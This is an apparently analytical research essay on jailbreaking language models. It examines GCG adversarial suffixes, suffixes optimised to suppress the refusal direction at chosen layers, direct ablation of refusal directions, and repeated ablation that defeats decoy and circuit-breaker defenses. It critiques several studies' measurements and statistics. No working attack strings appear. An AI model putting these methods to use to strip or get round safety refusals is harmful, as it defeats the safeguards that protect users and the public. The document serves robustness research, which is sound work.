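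Researchers could test that by reversing an earlier effect of one attack and checking whether other attacks still work. For example, they could restore the attention that a GCG suffix draws away from the request, then make the same correction for a hand-written jailbreak. If the suffix failed and the hand-written jailbreak still worked, the two attacks would be taking different routes. This correction would be less likely than subtracting a jailbreak vector to stop every attack regardless of how each one works, because it wouldn't directly add a refusal signal.

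## Can attacks aimed at chosen internal sites show where refusal sits?

Researchers can choose an internal effect and search for a suffix that produces it, rather than finding a suffix first and then measuring its effects inside the model. If a suffix that suppresses the refusal direction at one layer and token position works on many requests, refusal may depend on that site. If suffixes work only when they suppress the direction throughout the network, refusal may be spread out. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) tried this in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* and concluded that refusal is distributed, although an earlier version of the study had concluded that it is localized.

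### Five objectives

Ordinary GCG rewards a suffix for making an agreeable opening more likely. Cakar and colleagues instead rewarded suffixes for reducing the activation's component along the refusal direction, and they varied where this reduction counted:

- The single-site objective counts one token position at one layer, the layer where ablating the direction worked best. It rewards a component close to zero.
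- The negative objective uses the same site but rewards pushing the component below zero, so that the activation points away from refusal.
- The one-layer objective counts every token position at that layer.
- The one-position objective counts every layer at one token position.
- The global objective counts every layer and every position.

Each objective corresponds to a hypothesis about where refusal sits. If refusal depends on one site, the single-site objective should do at least as well as the global one, which mostly targets sites that don't matter. If many sites carry refusal, suppressing it at one should leave the others working, so the global objective should do better.

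The researchers searched for one universal suffix per objective and tested it on held-out harmful prompts from Arditi and colleagues' dataset. For comparison, they tested an ordinary GCG suffix, the prompts with no suffix, and direct ablation of the refusal direction.

### From localized to distributed

The study began as *Improving GCG* (2025), a Harvard course paper by Kehe, Cakar and Guan that attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table compares the course paper's results with those of the published 2026 paper. The phrase check only searches replies for a list of refusal phrases, while Llama Guard and HarmBench are models that classify replies as harmful or not.

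| | Phrase check, 2025 | Phrase check, 2026 | Llama Guard, 2025 | Llama Guard, 2026 | HarmBench, 2025 | HarmBench, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-site | 82% | 84% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| Negative | 82% | 81% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| One-layer | 71% | 81% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| One-position | 74% | 76% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Global | 75% | 91% | 0% | 9% | 0% | 1% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 76% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
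| No suffix | 39% | 39% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct ablation | 98% | 98% | 50% | 54% | 56% | 62% |

On the phrase check, the single-site suffix beat the global one by 7 percentage points in 2025 and lost to it by 7 points in 2026. The course paper concluded only that targeting a single site may make the search more efficient. The abstract of *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, reported that suppression at a single site was more effective and suggested that safety representations are "causally localized rather than redundantly distributed". The abstract published in June 2026 differs only in its title and the two sentences on this point, which now favor the global objective and a distributed mechanism.

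For the course paper, the researchers ran the activation-based searches on the harmful training prompts in Arditi and colleagues' dataset and computed a refusal direction for each layer themselves. The published version used different training prompts and took the direction from a different source. It also seems to have used a newer version of Llama Guard, although its text and results table list different versions.

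Any of these changes could affect the ranking. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that the computing needed to break a model varied by up to about five times between categories of harm, so a different mix of training prompts could change how far a search gets before it stops. A new direction changes the target. Direct ablation uses no suffix, yet its HarmBench score rose from 56% to 62%, which could reflect the new direction or chance variation in the replies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions from attack success rates are based on comparing unlike things, and comparing these two versions risks the same problem.

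The reversal comes almost entirely from the global objective, which gained 16 points. The one-layer objective gained 10, and no other objective moved by more than 2. These are the two objectives that count every token position, so the new prompts or direction may have helped that kind of objective. With only one suffix for each, though, the pattern could also be luck.

### What the phrase check counted

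With no suffix, the phrase check counted 39% of replies as successful attacks, while both content judges counted none. The model was probably refusing in words that weren't on the phrase check's list.

The global suffix's 91% therefore probably overstates how often it drew out harmful answers. Llama Guard judged 9% of the replies harmful and HarmBench judged 1%, so in well over four-fifths of the supposed successes neither judge found a harmful answer. The model was capable of giving them, since HarmBench found harmful answers to 62% of prompts under direct ablation. The suffixes may have made it refuse in unusual words, change the subject or produce nonsense. In another experiment in the same paper, the smallest Gemma 3 model became incoherent under attack and still got a perfect phrase-check score.

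HarmBench reverses the 2026 ranking, with 4% for the single-site suffix and 1% for the global one. The single-site suffix also scored higher on HarmBench in 2025, by 6% to 0%. HarmBench is the only judge that ranks the two suffixes the same way in both versions, and its ranking contradicts the published conclusion. This is still poor evidence for localization, because Llama Guard ranked the global suffix higher in 2026 and the HarmBench scores are so low that a few misjudged replies could affect the ranking. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared leading judge models with human labels on replies to adversarial attacks and found that the judges did no better than chance on average.

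### Sampling error and search luck

The course paper doesn't give the size of its test set, but the full set probably has 572 prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, built a multilingual dataset from Arditi and colleagues' English prompts and tested on 572 harmful ones. That is the sum of the 100 and 159 requests in the two tests by Arditi and colleagues described earlier and the 313 forbidden prompts in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024).

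For two suffixes with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ prompts, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 572 prompts, the estimated error is 1.9 points for the 2026 comparison and 2.4 points for the 2025 one. The 7-point gaps are 3.6 and 2.9 times as large, so the choice of test prompts is unlikely to explain either. The true error is probably somewhat smaller, because both suffixes were tested on the same prompts. With only 100 prompts, the errors would be 4.7 and 5.8 points, and neither gap would be convincing.

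But this calculation only covers how two particular strings would compare on new prompts. The hypothesis is about objectives, and each objective could have produced many other strings. A search depends on its starting point and makes partly random choices, so running it again gives a different suffix with a different score. These differences can be large. The suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues made with a single objective ranged from almost useless to effective on 60% of requests. Each of those suffixes came from a search on one request, so a search over many requests may vary less, but one suffix isn't enough to tell how much.

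Suppose repeated searches with the same objective have scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. If two objectives are equally good and each is searched once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 14 points, and the scores differ by 7 points or more 62% of the time. Chance would determine which objective scored higher, so two versions of the study could easily disagree. More test prompts wouldn't help, because they would only make the measurements of the same two strings more precise.

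### A broader objective may just guide the search better

Cakar and colleagues give another explanation for their 2026 result. The global objective may have worked better because it gives the search a richer gradient signal, not because refusal is distributed.

GCG uses gradients to predict which token replacements will help, and these predictions are often wrong. A single-site objective scores each prompt on one number, while the global objective averages over every layer and position, or 1,600 numbers for a 32-layer model with a 50-token prompt. If most of these numbers fall when refusal weakens, their average may be a steadier guide than any one of them, even if only one site affects the reply.

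This matters most when a search stops early. The course paper attributes its low success rates to searches that were too short to converge. Its scores may therefore reflect how quickly each objective makes progress rather than how good a suffix it could eventually find, and an objective that starts slowly might score highest in a longer search.

The ranking could also mislead in the other direction, by making distributed refusal look localized. If activity at one site reflects refusal across the whole model, an objective aimed only at that site would find suffixes that weaken refusal everywhere.

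### Targeting a site doesn't isolate it

An objective specifies what the search rewards, but the suffix can also change anything else. Suppose the component along the refusal direction at the last template token is normally 5 at layer 13, and each of the next three layers adds 1, giving 6, 7 and 8. If a suffix lowers the component at layer 13 to zero, the later values fall to 1, 2 and 3 even if those layers still add 1 each, because the residual stream carries the change forward. The suffix must also have changed something in the layers before layer 13 to lower the component there.

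The single-site objective doesn't test whether suppression at one site is enough. This matters because in the July 2026 ablation study of Llama-3.1-8B, refusal nearly disappeared even when the researcher left the strongest layer intact.

The global objective has a different problem, which is that a suffix can't change the activations at the request's positions. Their contributions to the score stay constant and can't guide the search, so in practice the objective covers only the suffix and the template tokens after it. Direct ablation also removes the refusal direction at the request's tokens, which may be one reason it produced so many more harmful answers than any suffix.

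In one check of what their suffixes changed, Kehe and colleagues compared the activations for prompts with a suffix to those for the same prompts under direct ablation without a suffix. The cosine similarities were all about 1, and several were slightly above 1, which is impossible for a true cosine and suggests that numerical error was as large as the differences. They also measured Frobenius distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding values in two sets of activations. The distance from the ablated activations was about 360 with no suffix, about 390 with the single-site suffix and about 430 with the global one, so neither suffix brought the activations as a whole closer to the ablated ones.

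The distances don't justify their inference that ablation makes very small changes and the suffixes make much larger ones. The distance of 360 with no suffix is the size of the change that ablation makes. With the single-site suffix the distance is 390, so that suffix could have moved the activations by as little as 30 (390 minus 360) or as much as 750 (390 plus 360). The comparison also combines all layers and positions, so it can't show whether a suffix acted mainly at its target. The published paper leaves the comparison out.

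Reaching the internal target may not change the model's behavior either. *Exploring the use of Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks* (Le magicien quantique, 2024) also adapted GCG to avoid the part of activation space associated with refusal, and found that this wasn't enough to produce a working attack. A low success rate for an objective could therefore mean that the search missed its target or that it hit the target and the model still refused, and only the second would be evidence about where refusal sits.

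### A sounder test

A better version of the experiment would use the same model, training prompts and refusal direction for every objective, and run many searches with each. If scores vary between searches by 10 points, as in the example above, about 32 searches per objective would give an 80% chance of detecting a true 7-point difference. Running that many searches is feasible. The published paper also introduces a search method that is reportedly 33 times faster than GCG, although it was used with the ordinary output-based objective and would need to be adapted for this experiment.

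The searches would also need equal amounts of computation rather than equal numbers of steps, because a step can take less computation when the objective needs only the first half of the network. *Risk Under Pressure* recommends reporting the effort an attack takes, as computer security researchers do when they estimate the work needed to break a system. Here, the researchers could plot success against computing time for each objective. If the single-site curve rose more slowly than the global one but reached the same height, the difference would come from the search, not from where refusal sits.

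Comparing objectives that cover equal numbers of sites would separate the effect of where the sites are from the effect of how many there are. One objective could target the ten sites where ablation has the most effect, and another could target ten sites chosen at random. A third could target the same ten sites as the first, but with a random direction in place of the refusal direction. If the random sites or the random direction worked as well, the first objective's success would not be evidence that refusal sits at those ten sites.

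A content judge should grade the replies, and people should check a sample. The HarmBench scores of 4% and 1% on 572 prompts are only about 23 and 6 replies, so one person could read every apparent success.

Finally, the researchers would have to check that each suffix changed only the intended site. They could measure the component along the refusal direction at every layer and position, and compare it with its values under random suffixes of the same length. Most suffixes would probably fail this check, because changes carry forward through the residual stream. For a successful attack, the researchers could then restore the component to its original value at one site at a time. If restoring it at the target site made the model refuse again, and restoring it by the same amount at other sites did not, that would mean the attack depended on the target site.

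## Do universal attacks get harder as refusal becomes less narrow?

If universal attacks work because refusal is narrow, then models that stop refusing when a researcher removes one direction should also be the easiest to attack, and training that spreads refusal over more directions should make attacks harder. Researchers have collected data relevant to both predictions, although usually for other purposes and mostly with attacks fitted to single requests.

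### Ablation and attacks on the same models

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, compared ablation with attacks on eight models, using 159 harmful requests. For single-direction ablation, they removed the difference-in-means direction. For multi-direction ablation, they fitted a self-organizing map, a grid of 16 points that spread out to cover the data, to each model's activations on 4,000 harmful requests. They subtracted the mean activation on harmless requests from each point to get 16 candidate directions, then used an automated search to pick the best two to seven to remove.

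They compared these with GCG and with a newer attack, which combines a fixed template with a suffix adjusted for each request. The table gives the share of requests that each model answered harmfully.

| Model | Unmodified | One direction removed | Two to seven removed | GCG | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 59% | 33% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 15% | 88% | 2% | 91% |
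| Qwen 7B | 43% | 81% | 88% | 79% | 82% |
| Qwen 14B | 46% | 75% | 92% | 82% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13% | 88% | 94% | 40% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18% | 78% | 96% | 38% | 94% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7% | 39% | 96% | 5% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | 0% | 5% | 26% | 1% | 2% |

Llama 2 and Gemma 2 don't fit the first prediction. Removing one direction had no effect on Llama 2, yet GCG succeeded on a third of the requests. In Gemma 2, removing one direction worked on 39% of requests and GCG on only 5%. A single direction found with Wollschläger and colleagues' optimization method worked on 92% in Gemma 2, which makes the mismatch larger and shows that one direction is enough to control the model's refusal.

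The zero for Llama 2 is less certain, because Arditi and colleagues reported 22.6% for the same model with its default system prompt, and Piras and colleagues couldn't reproduce that figure.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two scores order the models. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ models, then for single-direction ablation and GCG

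$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 26}{8 \times 63} \approx 0.69$$

With only eight models, two unrelated orders would give a correlation at least this far from zero about 7% of the time.

Even this agreement comes entirely from the gap between the Qwen models and the rest. All four Qwen models rank above all four others on both measures, but the correlation is −0.4 among the Qwen models alone and −0.2 among the other four. The Qwen models also answered harmful requests most often without any intervention. This unmodified rate has a correlation of 0.90 with GCG success, higher than the correlation for ablation. GCG success may therefore mainly reflect how firmly these models refuse, rather than how many directions their refusal depends on.

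The choice of attack matters as much as the choice of model.

| | One direction removed | Two to seven removed | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Template attack | 0.31 | 0.79 | – |

GCG's scores correlate less with the template attack's than with ablation's. The template attack succeeded on over 90% of requests on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, so GCG's low scores on those models reflect a poor search more than robust models. The highest correlation, 0.79, is between the template attack and multi-direction ablation, the stronger method of each kind. But that figure depends heavily on Llama 2 and the Mistral model, which have the lowest scores on both. The other six models all score between 82% and 96% on these two measures, so the differences between them are too small to rank them well.

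A more basic problem with using this table to study universal attacks is that GCG fitted a separate suffix to each request, whereas ablation removed the same directions for all of them. In the toy model, if each request sets off only one detector, success on single requests is no evidence of how many detectors there are. A proper test would compare ablation results with universality scores on the same models.

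### Larger models

Larger models might be harder to attack because their refusal involves more directions, as Winninger's results on Qwen3 suggested. Cakar and colleagues attacked the Gemma 3 family with their faster search method and a fixed computing budget. The success rate fell from 58% on the 1-billion-parameter model to 34% at 4 billion and 0% at 12 billion, so they didn't try the 27-billion model. They suggest that larger models may encode safety in more distributed subspaces, but they didn't measure this in Gemma 3, and their test of where refusal is located used only Llama 2.

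The search may have been too short for the larger models. Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens can't explain why success fell as the models grew, because the whole family shares it, though Cakar and colleagues point out that it makes their kind of search harder. Google may also have trained the larger models to refuse more reliably, and they couldn't separate this effect from the other causes.

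The scores also came from the phrase check that seems to have counted many of Llama 2's refusals as successes. Some of the 58% may therefore be refusals too, and the true decline with size may be smaller.

The table from Piras and colleagues contains two pairs of related models that differ mainly in size. From Qwen 7B to Qwen 14B, the success rate of ablating one direction fell from 81% to 75%, while GCG's rose from 79% to 82%. From Qwen2.5 3B to 7B, ablation's success rate fell from 88% to 78%, and GCG's fell from 40% to 38%. Ablation was slightly less effective in the larger models, while GCG's success rate changed little. The size differences are small compared with the twelvefold range in Gemma 3, so this is only weak evidence against the distributed explanation.

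Removing one direction from each Gemma 3 model would be a better test. If this stopped refusals as easily at 12 billion parameters as at 1 billion, a weak search or firmer training would be the more likely cause.

### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Comparing versions of one model avoids many of the differences between model families. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* describes a method that fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. In some of the training passes, the method removes the refusal direction from the activations, so the model has to learn to refuse using other signals. Because training changes the direction, the method recalculates it every few steps.

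The method is based on the idea that attacks work by suppressing this direction. To test this, the researchers took successful prompts from four kinds of attack and reset the component along the refusal direction to its average for unattacked harmful requests. Success rates fell sharply for all four. This fits their view, but the reset, like subtracting a jailbreak vector, adds a refusal signal, so it might stop an attack even if the attack worked in some other way.

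The table compares the method with ordinary refusal training on the same data and with continuous adversarial training, which adds the most damaging small changes it can find to the token embeddings during training. The fixed templates are hand-written jailbreaks, the closest thing to a universal attack in the study.

| Model and training | Direction removed | GCG | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
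| Llama 3 8B, original | 53.3% | 27.1% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 50.8% | 28.3% | 7.2% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 36.5% | 11.8% | 8.0% |
| Refusal feature adversarial training | 10.4% | 13.3% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 85.6% | 63.5% | 72.9% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 70.0% | 57.5% | 15.3% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 67.2% | 19.9% | 10.1% |
| Refusal feature adversarial training | 21.1% | 16.6% | 6.5% |
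| Gemma 7B, original | 92.8% | 61.4% | 26.2% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 44.2% | 54.7% | 9.9% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 64.4% | 14.9% | 9.4% |
| Refusal feature adversarial training | 18.8% | 11.6% | 9.9% |

Refusal feature adversarial training made both ablation and GCG much less effective, which fits the second prediction. But continuous adversarial training reduced GCG's success by nearly as much, or slightly more in Llama 3, while ablating the refusal direction still worked on 37 to 67% of requests. A model can therefore become harder to attack with GCG while still depending heavily on one direction. Ordinary refusal training on Gemma halved the success of ablation but barely affected GCG.

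The results for the fixed templates don't support the prediction either. On Gemma, all three kinds of training cut the templates' success to about 10%. On Mistral, ordinary refusal training accounted for most of the drop.

The study shows that removing one direction no longer worked well, but it didn't measure how widely refusal had spread inside the models. Refusal could now depend on several directions, or the usual estimate could be missing the important one.

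### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes training that reroutes a model's internal representations when it processes harmful content. The training aims to disrupt harmful answers, but no part of it specifically spreads refusal over more directions. The researchers started a harmful answer for the model and compared its activations with and without the training as it continued. The activations changed direction, and their norms often became much larger. This confirms that the training altered the representations, but it doesn't measure how many directions or layers refusal depends on.

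Huang and colleagues reached 25% on the hardened version of Llama 3 with a single universal suffix, against 2.5% for GCG. GCG had the advantage of using the hardened model's own gradients and fitting a suffix to each request, while Huang and colleagues made their suffix on the ordinary Llama 3 with requests from a different dataset. At least one of their 50 suffixes worked for 65% of requests. They took the 2.5% from the earlier paper instead of running GCG again, so differences in setup could explain part of the tenfold gap, but probably not all of it.

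A low GCG score on a hardened model is therefore poor evidence that universal attacks have become difficult. Huang and colleagues tested their universal suffixes on 50 held-out requests from the dataset they had used for the search. The suffixes succeeded 74% of the time on the Llama 3 version and 90% on a Mistral version. The Mistral result is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that attacks measure localization, because Piras and colleagues reached only 26% on that model by removing up to seven directions. The two studies used different requests, and the suffix would probably do worse on Piras and colleagues' requests, as it did for Llama 3. Still, one transferred suffix may work at least as well as removing several directions.

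To measure how much harder circuit breakers make universal attacks, we would need to compare how often the same suffix succeeds on the model with and without them. The suffix might exploit a part of the refusal mechanism that circuit-breaker training leaves unchanged.

### Varied refusal openings

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measured internal spread directly. The measure, stable rank, starts from a matrix $M$ with one row for each harmful request, containing the difference between that request's activation and the harmless mean. If $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the matrix's singular values, its stable rank is

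$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Suppose there are ten requests and each row has length 1. If all the rows point the same way, the stable rank is 1. If eight point along one axis and two along a perpendicular axis, the squared singular values are 8 and 2, and the stable rank is $10/8 = 1.25$. If five point along each axis, the stable rank is 2. The ordinary rank is 2 in both of the last two cases, because it counts every axis equally however few requests use it.

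Stable rank has a direct connection to the toy model. For $k$ vectors of length 1 with pairwise cosine $c$, it equals

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}$$

which is exactly the effective number of detectors. If these vectors were the detectors' directions, the shortest universal shift would have length $m\sqrt{\mathrm{sr}}$. Tripling the stable rank from 1 to 3 would then make the shift only about 1.7 times as long. Activations show what a model represents, though, not necessarily what its detectors read, so this is a rough guide.

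Labunets argues that refusal is concentrated partly because most training refusals start the same way. For a refusal that begins with token $r$, the gradient of the training loss at the final layer is

$$g = -w_r + Wp$$

where $w_r$ is the vector that the model uses to score that token, and $Wp$ is the average of all such vectors weighted by the model's current predictions. Training moves activations against the gradient, toward $w_r$. If every refusal begins with "I", every example pulls toward the same vector. In the matrix that records each refusal's first token, the stable rank is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common one. It is 1.25 if 80% start with "I", and 8 if eight openings are equally common.

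Labunets tested this on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, by fine-tuning separate copies to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The number of different first tokens across a copy's refusals was 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16. Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied first tokens led to a higher stable rank in the middle and later layers, and removing one direction reduced refusals less. In the original model, sets of real harmful requests with more varied refusals showed a similar pattern.

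The effect may not carry over to other models or requests. Labunets tested the ablation on the same prompts that the direction came from, so the results don't show how well removing one direction works on new requests. The original model's activations also had low stable ranks, around 1 to 3, in sets of 60 requests.

Labunets didn't test universal attacks or any other jailbreak prompts, and left open whether a higher rank makes them harder to find. The fine-tuned copies would suit such a test well because they share a base model and their spread differs by a measured amount. A researcher could train each copy on harmful requests instead of chemistry questions, then run the same number of searches for universal attacks on each.

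Varied refusal openings could make some attacks easier. Suppose a model has a 96% chance of starting a refusal and a 4% chance of starting with "Sure". If all refusals begin with "I", that token is 24 times as likely as "Sure". If eight openings share the 96% equally, each is only three times as likely. If the model always picks its most likely token, a suffix then needs a much smaller change in relative probability to make it start with "Sure", even though the stable rank is higher.

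### Decoy directions

Ablation can also fail because a defense leads the researcher to remove the wrong direction. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) built a defense to do this in *Decoy Direction Optimization*. They changed only one MLP unit in each of several layers, so that it responds to activation along the refusal direction by writing a large decoy vector at right angles to it. The model's activations on harmful and harmless requests then differ mostly along the decoy, so the difference-in-means method finds the decoy instead of the direction that controls refusal.

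Suppose harmful requests are normally 3 units further along the refusal axis than harmless ones, and the decoy adds 30 units along a second axis. The difference in means becomes $(3, 30)$, which is almost parallel to the decoy. An attacker who ablates this direction at every layer removes the decoy early in the network. If a later layer then writes a new refusal signal of $(3, 0)$, ablation leaves $(2.97, -0.30)$, so 99% of the signal along the refusal axis remains.

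In Llama 3 8B, the decoys reduced the success rate of standard ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%. They had to be optimized to distort the estimate, since randomly chosen decoys only reduced the success rate to 72.3%. The original refusal mechanism was still there, but someone who saw only the 1.8% might conclude that refusal had become widely distributed.

Muhamed and colleagues then let the attacker estimate a new direction with the earlier ablations still active, and repeat this for up to eight rounds. The attack success rate reached 65% against a version with more varied decoys. The same procedure raised the rate from 1.1% to 75% against circuit breakers, and from 4.4% to 60% against refusal feature adversarial training. Those two defenses contain no deliberate decoys, but their low attack success rates under standard ablation were just as misleading.

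The number of rounds an attacker needs is an imperfect measure of how spread out refusal is, because an extra round can help either by removing another refusal signal or by correcting a bad estimate from an earlier round. Repeated ablation can also damage the model. After eight rounds, the model with refusal feature adversarial training scored 4.0 on a test of conversation quality, down from 7.4 before the attack.

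Another defense can make ablation look ineffective even when it removes refusal completely. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trains models to give fluent but wrong answers after ablation. In the seven models where the training met the study's targets, 51 to 90% of answers to new hazardous requests contained a fatal error. A judge that requires accurate instructions could score the ablation as a failure even though the model had stopped refusing. By design, the defense has no effect on jailbreak prompts, so ablation could look much less effective while universal attacks worked as well as before.

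### Several defenses on one model

Muhamed and colleagues also tested six trained defenses on Llama 3 8B, so the defenses can be compared on the same model. Besides the methods above, they included latent adversarial training, which trains the model against harmful changes to its activations. RepBend and the two triplet methods reshape how the model represents harmful and harmless content.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Standard ablation | GCG | Fixed templates |
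|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 27.7% | 2.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Refusal feature adversarial training | 4.4% | 30.6% | 0.0% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Triplet, adversarial version | 7.7% | 22.2% | 20.9% |
| Triplet | 18.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.2% |

Every defense made standard ablation far less effective, but GCG success ranged from 0.4% to 30.6%. Among the six trained defenses, the rank correlation between ablation success and GCG success is −0.31. Six defenses are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the results show no sign of the positive one that the second prediction requires.

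The clearest mismatch is in the results for refusal feature adversarial training. In the original study, it halved GCG's success on Llama 3, but here GCG succeeded slightly more often than on the undefended model. The two studies may have tested different trained copies, though their baselines were almost the same, at 27.1% and 27.7%. The evidence that this training makes GCG harder is therefore weaker than the original results suggested.

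The decoys create the opposite problem. They made both GCG and ablation much less effective, so the two measurements agree, but the defense was not designed to spread refusal. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that the decoy units feed some refusal-related signal back into the model, making refusal harder for a suffix to suppress. If so, the decoys act partly as a small backup mechanism, and GCG success fell more because of this redundancy than because the original mechanism became broader.

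The fixed templates are again the closest thing to a universal attack, but they worked on only 2.9% of requests in the original model, so a defense could reduce their success only slightly. Huang and colleagues' transferred suffixes would be more informative because at least one works on a hardened version. Testing those suffixes on all eight versions, and running a new universal search on each, would show whether the defenses make universal attacks harder or only make GCG's usual search fail.
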